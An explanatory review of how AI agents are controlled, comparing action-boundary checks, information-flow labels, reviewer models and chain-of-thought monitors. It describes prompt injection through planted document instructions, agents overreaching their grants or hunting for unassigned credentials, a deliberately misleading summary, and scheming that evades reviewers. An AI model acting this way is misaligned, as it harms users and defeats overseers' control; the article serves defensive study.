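# Consequence-Based and Intent-Based Control of AI Agents

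## What is the difference between checking actions and checking intent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a mail account or a web browser, that it uses to carry out tasks. Because an agent can delete files and move money, developers add checks that can stop an action before it does damage. These checks differ in the evidence they use. Consequence-based control uses the proposed action and its effects, regardless of the agent's reasons. Intent-based control uses evidence of what the agent is trying to do, drawn from what it has read, what it writes while reasoning, or what happens inside the model. Neither name is a standard term. Security engineers talk about authorization, guardrails and sandboxes, while alignment researchers talk about monitoring and oversight. A product described by any of these words may use either kind of evidence or both.

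The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies as problems to catch. An agent can make a mistake while trying to help, and it can pursue an unsanctioned strategy without taking any forbidden action.

### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to archive the old files in a shared folder and email the team a summary. The assistant's language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as moving a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant would work in much the same way.

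The harness first assembles a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the employee's request. The model reads the prompt and generates a response. Many current models begin with a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as listing the folder's contents. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now reads the file names along with its original instructions. The next calls might open a document and then move it. The loop continues until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Bolin points out that a single request can take hundreds of calls.

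The model only proposes tool calls and the harness executes them, so a check can run after the model proposes a call and before the call takes effect. This point is the action boundary.

The loop is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions that someone has hidden in a document may steer the agent as if its user had given them. This can happen because everything the agent learns arrives in the same prompt as its instructions. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to mark how much weight it should carry, but the model still reads a stranger's document alongside its user's request.

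### Five places to look

A defense can collect evidence at five points in the loop, starting with the agent's inputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for human approval with automated checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans file contents, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning.

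A monitor, a program that is often itself a language model, can also read the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and raise an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this reasoning may reveal more than the agent's other output. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final result is good and do not directly grade the reasoning, so it can contain things that training discourages in the output, such as a plan to cheat.

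The reasoning text, however, omits some of the computation behind a decision. That computation appears only in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving input and producing output. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as deception in those numbers.

The fourth place is the proposed action, meaning the tool call with all its details filled in. *Faramesh*, a design for a control layer around agents, draws the line at this point with unusual sharpness. *Faramesh* (2026) calls everything before the boundary "reasoning space", which it treats as opaque and untrusted, and everything after it "execution space". Its check is a function

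B(A, P, S) → {permit, defer, deny},

where A is the action in a standardized form, P is the policy (the rules the check applies) and S is the current state of the system. An action runs if and only if the function returns "permit". The formula has no term for the agent's reasons. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor if it covers every access, the agent cannot alter it and it is simple enough to verify.

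*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explains why an action should be checked late, even after the user has made a request and perhaps approved a plan. An agent builds an action in several stages, and the final action may differ materially from the request or the plan. An approval may cover an earlier version of the action, or the policy may have changed since the approval. For example, the employee might approve a plan to archive forty files from 2019, but the resulting call might name the whole folder.

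Last, a defense can focus on the effect. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes that the system save a copy of the relevant state before any destructive step, so that it can restore that state if something goes wrong. This would recover a deleted file but would not help with an email that the team has already read.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists actions, internal activations and the chain of thought as possible sources of evidence for monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both.

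### What a verdict rests on

One way to classify a defense is to imagine changing only the agent's reasoning while the tool call and its circumstances stay the same. For example, the office assistant proposes to delete a folder. In one version, it describes the folder as a duplicate in its chain of thought. In another, it mentions getting rid of the folder before anyone notices. If the defense's verdict could differ between the two versions, the defense uses intent-based evidence. Otherwise, it judges the action.

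Fokou's system is close to a pure case of consequence-based control. It is designed for an agent that may be fully compromised, and it checks only the actions the agent proposes. The tests accordingly leave out the model and send harmful tool calls directly to the boundary. At the other extreme, a monitor like the one Korbak and colleagues describe could detect a worrying goal in an agent's chain of thought even if the agent has done nothing wrong so far.

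Language models that review other models' actions are harder to classify. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model examines the riskier tool calls before they run and decides whether the user authorized them. Based on the evidence it uses, this is consequence-based control, although the reviewer must infer the user's intent, as distinct from the agent's. For example, after a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only the local ones. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and withholds tool outputs because injected instructions arrive there.

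Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, does nearly the same job using different information. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely. The reviewer assesses what the user wanted, where Codex is working, what the security policy allows and how much harm the action could do. According to OpenAI's documentation, it typically sees the user's messages, the proposed action, tool outputs and the progress updates Codex has shown the user. Some of this is evidence of Codex's intent, so Auto-review checks both actions and intent.

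Showing the reviewer more evidence and showing it less both have drawbacks. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a small test set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages too, the reviewer let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A reviewer without tool results also cannot trace where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

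Permissions that come from the user's request also seem to fall between checking actions and checking intent. In *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a phone, the request fixes the scope of what the agent may do, and material the agent reads along the way can only supply missing details. If the user wants a hotel's address in a calendar entry, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation. If the same confirmation tells the agent to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not do so, because the user didn't ask for that. *AIRGuard* (2026) states the general rule that content may inform the agent, but only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize a side effect. This kind of defense uses one of the agent's inputs, the request, but only to judge whether the action is allowed. It draws no conclusion from the request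 about the agent's aims, so it is consequence-based.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, distinguish limits that people state from limits that a model infers. A rule that lets an agent read only files in the project folder needs no interpretation. A model that must decide whether reading the system's password file is relevant to fixing a bug has to guess at much that the user never said. In their survey of 21 production systems, as of April 2026, 16 let users configure the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted written policies. By their count, none used a model to check each action against the user's original prompt. That seems inconsistent with Claude Code's auto mode, because Claude Code is one of the systems they discuss and Anthropic's reviewer does much of what the category describes.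 OpenAI released Auto-review the same month. The preference for stated limits is well documented, but it is no longer true that nobody deploys inferred ones.

### Two meanings of "intent"

The word "intent" causes much of the difficulty in comparing these defenses. In security writing, it mostly means what the user wanted and authorized. Wang and colleagues see the core problem of agent security as judging whether an agent's action matches the user's intent, and the agent's own motives play little part in that judgment.

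Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give this usage a formal shape. Take an action a, the user's true intent i, and the authority A that the user has granted for the task (the grant). Write auth(a) for the authority the action exercises, and adv(a) for the case where the action obeys a malicious request or an injected instruction. The action is safe in their sense when three conditions hold together:

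- competence, C(a): a accomplishes i
- restraint, R(a): auth(a) ⊆ A
- resistance, B(a): not adv(a)

An action that breaks the restraint condition is overreach, which means using more authority than the grant allows. Overreach doesn't require a bad motive. Li and Zhao give the example of a command to delete user 7731. The text of the command contains nothing harmful, so whether it does harm depends on who asked for it and what they were entitled to ask for.

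They also argue that training cannot teach a model to respect the grant, because the grant is absent from the text the model reads. This is too strong as a general claim. Bolin shows that Codex puts a description of the sandbox in the prompt, including any folders the agent may write to, so the model can read much of its grant. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because many requests don't state their limits and a model can ignore a limit it has read.

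Alignment researchers usually use "intent" to mean what the agent, rather than the user, is trying to bring about. Korbak and colleagues, for example, propose to monitor chains of thought for the model's "intent to misbehave". The user's messages provide little evidence of this intent, so the evidence has to come from the agent's reasoning, its internal activity or a pattern in its behavior.

Checking actions and checking intent can give different results. Anthropic describes "overeager" agents that understand the user's goal and sincerely try to help, but take initiative the user would not have approved. Such an agent violates the user's intent without any ill intent of its own, so a monitor that searches its reasoning for hostility will find none. Conversely, an agent with a hidden aim may do only things the user has allowed.

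A paper's title does little to show which meaning of "intent" the paper uses. *Faramesh* uses "intent" for the plan that the agent submits for approval. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses it for authorization, which it divides by source. The organization, the agent's role and the developer supply trusted intent. The user does not, and the defense checks the user's objective against the trusted sources. A lower-ranking source may fill in what a higher one leaves open but cannot permit what the higher one forbids, which matters when the user intends harm.

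In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI system wants, from "option control", which shapes what it is able to do. He compares them to how a society prevents crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Readers could easily confuse this distinction with the one between checking intent and checking actions, but Carlsmith is sorting ways to influence an agent, whereas intent-based and consequence-based control differ in the evidence they use to judge it. An intent-based check can therefore be a form of option control. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks its next step looks for a bad motive but changes only the agent's options. The seventh essay accordingly places oversight, the processes that notice and respond to bad behavior,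 under option control.

### Five ways the office assistant can fail

The employee's request was to archive the old files and email the team a summary. Five things could go wrong with it.

The assistant may mistakenly delete the only copy of a file that is still in use. For example, it might remove a price list that the sales team consults every week, because no one has edited the list for three years and the assistant takes it for a leftover duplicate. In Anthropic's terms, this is an honest mistake about the "blast radius", or how much damage an action can do.

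One of the old documents may contain a planted instruction for AI assistants to forward the client list to an outside address. The assistant opens the document to decide whether it is old, reads the instruction and follows it.

The user may be dishonest. Suppose an employee who expects an audit wants to remove certain records, and disguises this by asking an assistant to do a routine tidy-up and then send the team a cheerful email. The assistant does exactly what the employee asked and has no reason to suspect anything. A check that only compares the assistant's actions with the user's request will approve every step, which is why *MobileGrail* adds that a user's authorization does not override the safety policy. It gives the example of a user who explicitly orders a harassing message.

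The assistant may use an administrator credential that nobody gave it. If the archive folder rejects its first attempt to write there, the assistant might find an administrator's password in an old setup file, log in with it, and finish the job. The employee would see a completed task. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Li and Zhao observe that a score recording only whether an agent refused or complied cannot capture this kind of failure.

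Finally, the assistant may deliberately write a misleading summary. It has permission to read the files and email the recipients, but it words the message to give the team a false picture of what the files contained.

| Failure | Did the user authorize it? | What is the agent trying to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | No | Complete the task |
| Planted instruction | No | Follow an order that came from the document |
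| Dishonest user | Yes, against the employer's interests | Complete the task |
| Administrator credential | The task, but not the credential | Complete the task |
| Misleading summary | The email, but not the deception | Mislead the team |

In three of the five cases the agent is trying to complete the task, so evidence about its aims would show nothing sinister. With the misleading summary, by contrast, checking the action would not reveal the agent's aims, because the tool call that sends the summary could be identical to one from an assistant that had merely misread the files. A colleague who compared the email with the archive could discover that it was wrong, but not whether the assistant meant it to be. Trębacz and colleagues warn users of Auto-review about this limit. They do not offer the tool as protection against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its overseers do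 not share, because such a model can still submit a request that looks benign.

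## How does a check on actions work?

Most checks on AI agents borrow from two ideas that security engineers developed in the 1970s. One is the reference monitor, for which James Anderson set three criteria in 1972. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies them to coding agents. The first criterion is that the monitor covers every access. For the office assistant, this means every file operation and every email must go through the check, including any that the assistant starts indirectly by running a script. The second is that the monitor is protected from tampering, so the assistant cannot edit the rules or turn the check off. The third is that people can verify the monitor, which rules out a check too complicated for any engineer to establish how it will behave.

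A rule written into the agent's prompt meets none of the three, as Li, Huang and colleagues point out. The model may fail to follow the rule, and nobody can prove in advance how a language model will interpret it.

The other idea is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. A program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. An ordinary program does a few fixed things, so its developer can list those permissions once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this is harder for an agent because a language model can carry out so many functions that it resembles all possible programs at once. The office assistant needs one set of permissions to archive files and another to book a trip, and somebody has to write both. Existing tools can enforce detailed rules on an agent's tool calls, but they don't determine where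 those rules should come from.

Deployed agents have few of the protections that this tradition produced. Li, Huang and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents, using documentation, source code and the research literature. They found equivalents for 11. They found 65 missing, most of them protections, such as separate privilege levels, limits on resource use and an audit log that the agent cannot alter. The rest were in between, such as protections that work only if the model cooperates. The researchers then tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16, refined it for 7, and changed the verdict from "missing" to "degraded" for 2.

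The number of missing mechanisms, 65, is not a count of vulnerabilities. The audit weights every textbook mechanism equally, whether it prevents theft or stops one program from hogging the processor. It also covers only protection inside the agent, so a good sandbox around the whole product would not change the count.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the employee wants the forty reports from 2019 archived, and the assistant proposes to move everything in the Reports folder. The check first puts this call into a standard form, because an agent could move a file with a dedicated tool, a shell command or a request to a cloud service, and one rule should cover all three. *AIRGuard* describes each call by its capability (moving files), its target (the Reports folder), its expected effect (the files leave their current location) and the resource that most directly prompted it, such as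 the user's message or a document.

The guard then compares the call with a record of the grant. The record lists who issued the authority, which agent or session holds it, which targets and capabilities it covers, when it expires, and what to do about anything it does not cover. Only a trusted issuer can create a grant, so a sentence in a document does not count as one. The authority for a single step may be narrower than the authority for the whole task but never wider. The employee's request covers moving files, so a check of the action type alone would allow this call.

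The call's arguments specify the whole folder, but the grant covers only forty files in it. In Li and Zhao's notation, auth(a) is not a subset of A.

The outcome now depends on the policy. The check could block the call and return an error, which the assistant would read before trying something else. It could also hold the call and ask the employee, or narrow the call to the forty files and run that version. If the assistant had listed the right files, the check would have allowed the call. *AIRGuard* has seven possible outcomes, which include running the action in a sandbox and inspecting a script before it runs. For sensitive calls, the guard also estimates the risk, but the estimate can only make the outcome stricter, so a call that looks harmless still needs authority.

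Some harm appears only across several steps. An agent may have good reason to read a file of passwords or to send data over the network, but doing one right after the other is a warning sign. The guard therefore keeps a record of earlier calls and becomes stricter when a sequence resembles a known harmful pattern.

The email to the team goes through the same process. Its target is the list of recipients, and the check can catch an outside address on that list no matter how it got there.

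### Can a model learn to stay within its grant?

Li and Zhao argue that a check outside the model is necessary because training cannot replace it. When a chatbot's answer is harmful, the harm is a function of the output alone, h(out(a)), so developers can label outputs as harmful or harmless and train a model to avoid the harmful ones. The harm in an agent's action also depends on the grant A and on where the instruction came from, and neither appears in the output. Li and Zhao conclude that a model trained on labeled outputs can learn only surface features that tend to accompany attacks, and they cite studies of models trained to resist injection as support.

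The usual scoring, which records only whether an agent refused or complied, misses overreach for a similar reason. Two agents that comply with a benign request get the same score even if one uses a tool limited to a single folder and the other uses a tool that reaches the entire account, because the scoring formula does not include auth(a).

Their evidence that models overreach in ordinary use comes from *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which they both co-wrote. The study tests how agents use "skills", which are written descriptions of a kind of task that tell an agent what it may do and which tools are relevant. The researchers built sets of skills and tools for email, online shopping and file systems, and ranked them on five levels of privilege that the models could not see. Many requests could be met either by a narrow tool or by a broader one that was easier to use. For example,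 a model could count messages with a tool that requires the name of the account and folder, or with a more powerful one that requires no input.

None of the requests in either task contained an attack. In the first task, ten models chose a skill for each of 600 requests. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of them, mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary. In the second task, the researchers assigned the right skill, showed the model the skill's full document, including its limits, and asked which tools it would call for 1,543 requests. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6%. When a broader tool required fewer details from the model, every model failed on at least 75% of requests.

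The scoring probably exaggerates the danger. In the second task, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as overreach, even if it is harmless. On the shopping requests, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time, which suggests that the answer was hard to work out from the documents. The models also named tools but never ran them, so the failure rates do not measure damage. Li and Zhao add that models almost never err by doing nothing, with a rate below 1.5%. That holds for six of the ten models on the second task, but GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer to 22.8% of requests.

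Even with a generous discount, the results show frequent overreach, and they fit poorly with Li and Zhao's explanation that models overreach because the grant is absent from what they read. If that were so, writing the limits into the prompt should largely solve the problem, but in the second task the models exceeded limits that were in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice.

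Once the grant is in the prompt, the argument that a model can't be trained to respect it also fails. A developer could write many grants, let the model act under each, and reward it for staying within them. Failure rates already differ widely between models. On the plainest requests in the second task, they ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 50.9% for GPT-5.5. On requests that mentioned several targets, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 28.1% of the time and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 failed 49.8%. The study does not show that training caused these differences, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst of all when a broader tool was more convenient. Fokou has more direct evidence that training changes what agents do, at least for blatant harm. In preliminary runs, three safety-trained models refused every harmful action they were asked to take, while a small model with less safety training readily proposed deleting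 files.

Training can therefore make overreach rarer, while a check at the action boundary stops actions that exceed the grant, however often the model proposes them. This claim is weaker than Li and Zhao's, but it is enough to justify the check.

### Rules and sandboxes

The simplest check is an allowlist, a list of the tools an agent may call. Argument rules add conditions on how it may call them. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A rule permits the refund tool only for a particular user account and only for amounts below 500. Even if the agent is confused or hijacked, it cannot issue a refund of 600. Such a rule is easy to verify and quick to apply. Fokou's Parallax uses a file of typically 50 to 200 rules, sorted into actions to deny, examine further or allow, and applies them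 in less than a millisecond.

An allowlist can also change as the task proceeds. In Parallax, the agent starts with a single tool that only loads groups of other tools. If the employee asks for a summary of some text, the agent doesn't need to load any group, so it would have no tool for carrying out an injected instruction to delete a file.

Writing the rules takes more work than enforcing them. *Progent* (2025) offers a wrapper for developers to place around an agent's tools, and prompts that have a language model draft the rules for a task and revise them after a tool call returns new information. This saves labor, but it again relies on a model to judge what the task requires. Progent still enforces the rules mechanically, so it applies a badly drafted rule as strictly as a good one.

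Rules on tool calls cover only actions taken through the tools. If an agent can run its own programs, one of them might write a file or open a network connection directly. A sandbox blocks these other paths. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose network settings let it reach only a gateway, which permits or blocks actions according to the rules. The sandbox thus meets Anderson's first criterion.

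The sandbox itself has to work, so Parallax tests it at startup. The agent process tries several things that should be impossible, such as writing a file to the computer or connecting to an unauthorized address, and if any of them succeeds, the system does not run. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) takes the requirement of verifiability further. It describes an agent running in a compartment of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that engineers have mathematically proved correct. The agent has a channel only to the functions that its task needs.

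A sandbox alone is too coarse for most office work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that a sandbox that permits outgoing email will also permit an email full of confidential data. To tell such an email from a harmless one, a check needs a record of where the contents came from.

### Labels that follow data

In the office example, the planted instruction was to forward the client list to an outside address. The assistant's job includes reading the list and sending email, but this action is wrong because a stranger's text led to it and the recipient has no right to the list. Information-flow control tracks both facts by attaching labels to data.

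Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and with the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

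{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Any untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. The system then applies two rules before a tool call:

- An action with serious consequences may run only if the decision to take it, and its arguments, came from trusted data.
- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is in the set of permitted readers.

With these rules alone, an agent would soon be unable to do anything. The first document it opened would be untrusted, and so would every decision it made afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted content in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the content along, such as by attaching it to an email, and the decision to send the email stays trusted. A developer can also relax the first rule to cover a message's recipient but not its body.

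Sometimes the agent must know what a document contains before it can decide what to do. It can then ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. A yes-or-no answer to a question like "Is this report from 2019?" leaves little room for an instruction, so the policy may let the agent act on it. The labels prevent a document from choosing the agent's actions, but the quarantined model can still give a wrong answer or a bad summary.

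CaMeL, a system from 2025, fixes the plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts details from untrusted content while the program runs. An interpreter executes the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses the tags to allow or deny each tool call. An instruction hidden in a document can cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong date or address, but it cannot add a step to the program. The policy can then deny a call that uses the wrong address, because the tag shows that the address came from a document.

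Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the two rules, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. They did not count an attack that altered some text without breaking a rule, so "none" means that no attack got the agent to do something the policy forbade.

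Agents with the protection completed far fewer tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Many of its failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids. Other failures came from the model's confusion about variables, and switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so current ones would probably fail less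 often from confusion, but they would still fail tasks that the rules forbid.

The perfect security score is also partly due to how the data was labeled. AgentDojo does not include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company would have to decide which data to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

Other defenses also trade useful work for security. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on tasks built from AgentDojo and a related benchmark. Some still gave protection when attackers adapted to them, especially those that restrict what the agent can do, a group in which the paper includes CaMeL. But most of the ten either gave up considerable useful work or remained insecure. CaMeL also needs preparation. Its planner writes code to process a tool's output before seeing any output,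 so it needs the format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave this out, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add it before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper considers this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

AgentDojo may still overstate how well systems of this type perform. Wang, Li and colleagues (*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026) report that most existing benchmarks state the whole task in the prompt, so a defense loses little by shutting out everything the agent reads later. Real tasks often depend on what the agent reads later, as when it must follow a project's configuration file. Their benchmark consists of tasks like these, and none of the eight defenses they tested on it was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

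### Undoing an action

For some actions, the user can recover from a check's mistake by restoring the copy that Parallax saved beforehand. By default, the system keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. If the assistant deletes the price list that the sales team consults every week, somebody will notice in time to restore it, but if it deletes a tax record that nobody opens until spring, the copy will be gone by then.

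Rollback allows a policy to be more permissive with local files and reserve strict rules for actions that can't be undone. Fokou recommends that a person approve irreversible actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or calling another company's service. But frequent approvals slow the work down, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

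### Reviewers that are models

Fixed rules work only for cases somebody foresaw. For other cases, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review rely on a second language model, which receives the user's messages and the proposed action.

Parallax gives its reviewer less information than either, showing it only the type and content of the proposed action and nothing about the conversation, the user or the task. This gives an attacker little opportunity to influence the reviewer, but the reviewer often lacks the information to decide. For example, deleting a temporary file could be routine cleaning or part of an attack, and the reviewer can't tell which from the file's name. In Fokou's tests, only three attacks got through Parallax's default settings, and all three were ambiguous actions that the reviewer judged harmless. The reviewer also blocked some legitimate commands, and Fokou warns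 that it might reach a different verdict on another run.

Engineers can prevent the agent from bypassing or tampering with such a reviewer, but they cannot verify it as they could verify a limit on refunds. Parallax and *AIRGuard* both limit how much they rely on the reviewer. In AIRGuard, a model's estimate of risk can never authorize an action. Parallax applies its fixed rules first and by default consults the reviewer at most 100 times a day. If the reviewer's result is uncertain, Parallax refers the action to a person and blocks it if nobody responds within five minutes.

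### Test results and whose tests they are

Fokou tested Parallax without the model by sending 280 harmful tool calls to the boundary. The default settings blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also blocked 18 of the 50 harmless actions. A classifier trained to recognize injected instructions in text caused most of these false alarms by mistaking ordinary file contents and emails for attacks. The default settings skip this classifier for seven types of action.

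The 98.9% figure comes from attacks that Fokou had already studied. Early runs exposed gaps in the rules, which Fokou closed with more rules and 17 new patterns before measuring the reported result. This is a normal way to improve a security policy, but a fair estimate of how it handles unfamiliar attacks would need new cases.

Zero false alarms in 50 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Even a rate of 1% would interrupt an agent two or three times in a task of 250 calls.

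Fokou also concludes that the system would stay safe with only its rules and classifiers. In the breakdown of all 280 cases, those two layers stopped 206 attacks, but stopping the other 74 required the reviewer model or a person.

*AIRGuard* keeps the model in the loop during its tests, which allows a comparison that Parallax's design rules out. It tests GPT-5.4-mini on 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks from DTAP-150, a set that draws on another team's platform. The agent ran first without a defense, then with the guard's policy written into its prompt, and then with the guard enforcing the policy on every tool call.

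| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced at the boundary | 4% | 75% |

The prompt made a small difference without reducing useful work. Enforcement made a much larger difference but reduced useful work by 11 percentage points. Because all three runs used the same model and tasks, the results are good evidence that enforcement, not just the policy's wording, stopped most of the attacks. They also fit the finding in *FORTIS* that models do not treat written limits as binding.

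How much the guard reduces completed work is less certain. The reduction was 12 to 18 points with three other models on the same tasks, but between zero and 4 points for all four models on a second test set, AgentTrap. Four of AIRGuard's five authors also worked on AgentTrap. Even without favoring its own system, a team that designs both a guard and a test is likely to have the same kinds of tasks in mind for each.

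When developers test their own system, the results can show that the mechanism works as designed and which of its parts make it effective. Because the developers chose the attacks, the results can't establish how often attacks will succeed in practice, and Ma and colleagues found that fixed sets of attacks often make defenses look stronger than they are. A company also can't use the results to predict how much of its work the check will obstruct, since that depends on how often its tasks require an agent to act on what it reads.

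## What harm gets past a check on actions?

A check on actions can work as designed and still let harm through. Sometimes the policy has a gap that someone could fill. In other cases, no check on actions could catch the harm, because the agent's actions look the same as legitimate work. Computer scientists identified part of this limit long before language models could use tools.

### What a monitor can enforce

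Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies one program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way, and so does a check at the action boundary. Such a monitor faces three restrictions:

- It sees only the current run. The policy must therefore be a test p that each run σ passes or fails by itself. If S is the set of a program's possible runs, the program complies if and only if p(σ) is true for every σ in S.
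- It cannot see the future. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later may excuse it.
- It has to act at some point, so every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. Roughly, it requires that some definable bad event never happens. "The assistant never emails anyone outside the company" is an example, because the assistant violates it the moment it tries to send such an email. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

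Schneider's monitor can keep a record of everything that has happened so far in the run. A check that evaluates each tool call alone can enforce even fewer rules. For example, it could not enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, because it has no record of whether the program has read one.

A monitor can never detect a violation of the policy "Every request eventually gets an answer," because however long an employee has waited, the answer might still come. The policy is therefore not a safety property. Adding a deadline, as in "Every request gets an answer within an hour," makes the policy stricter and lets a monitor detect a violation once the hour has passed.

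### Why secrecy depends on several runs

"The assistant does not reveal the secret" fails the first condition, because one run is not enough to show whether it is true. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system always outputs the secret bit, so it leaks the secret, but the first system could also have produced any single one of its runs. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, an observer would need to know what the system would have output for a secret of 0 to tell which system it was.

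Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods that researchers have since developed for specifying and monitoring such policies.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the idea to agents. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer looks fine. The policy is that for any two runs t and t′,

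if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) stands for the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs. D(hi(t)) is the part of the sensitive context that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case which slots are free. α(obs(t)) is the relevant part of what the agent discloses, here the slot it offers. If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, it must offer the same slot in both.

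A one-run monitor cannot enforce this policy. With only one run, t and t′ are the same, and a run always agrees with itself, so a single run never violates the policy. Any alarm would therefore be false, and a monitor that avoids false alarms could never raise an alarm.

Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge the two runs, three times in each of ten versions of the scenario. When the models saw one action at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3, but some models also blocked harmless runs about that often. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so they were not simply permissive. When they saw both runs together, which gave them the evidence they needed, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

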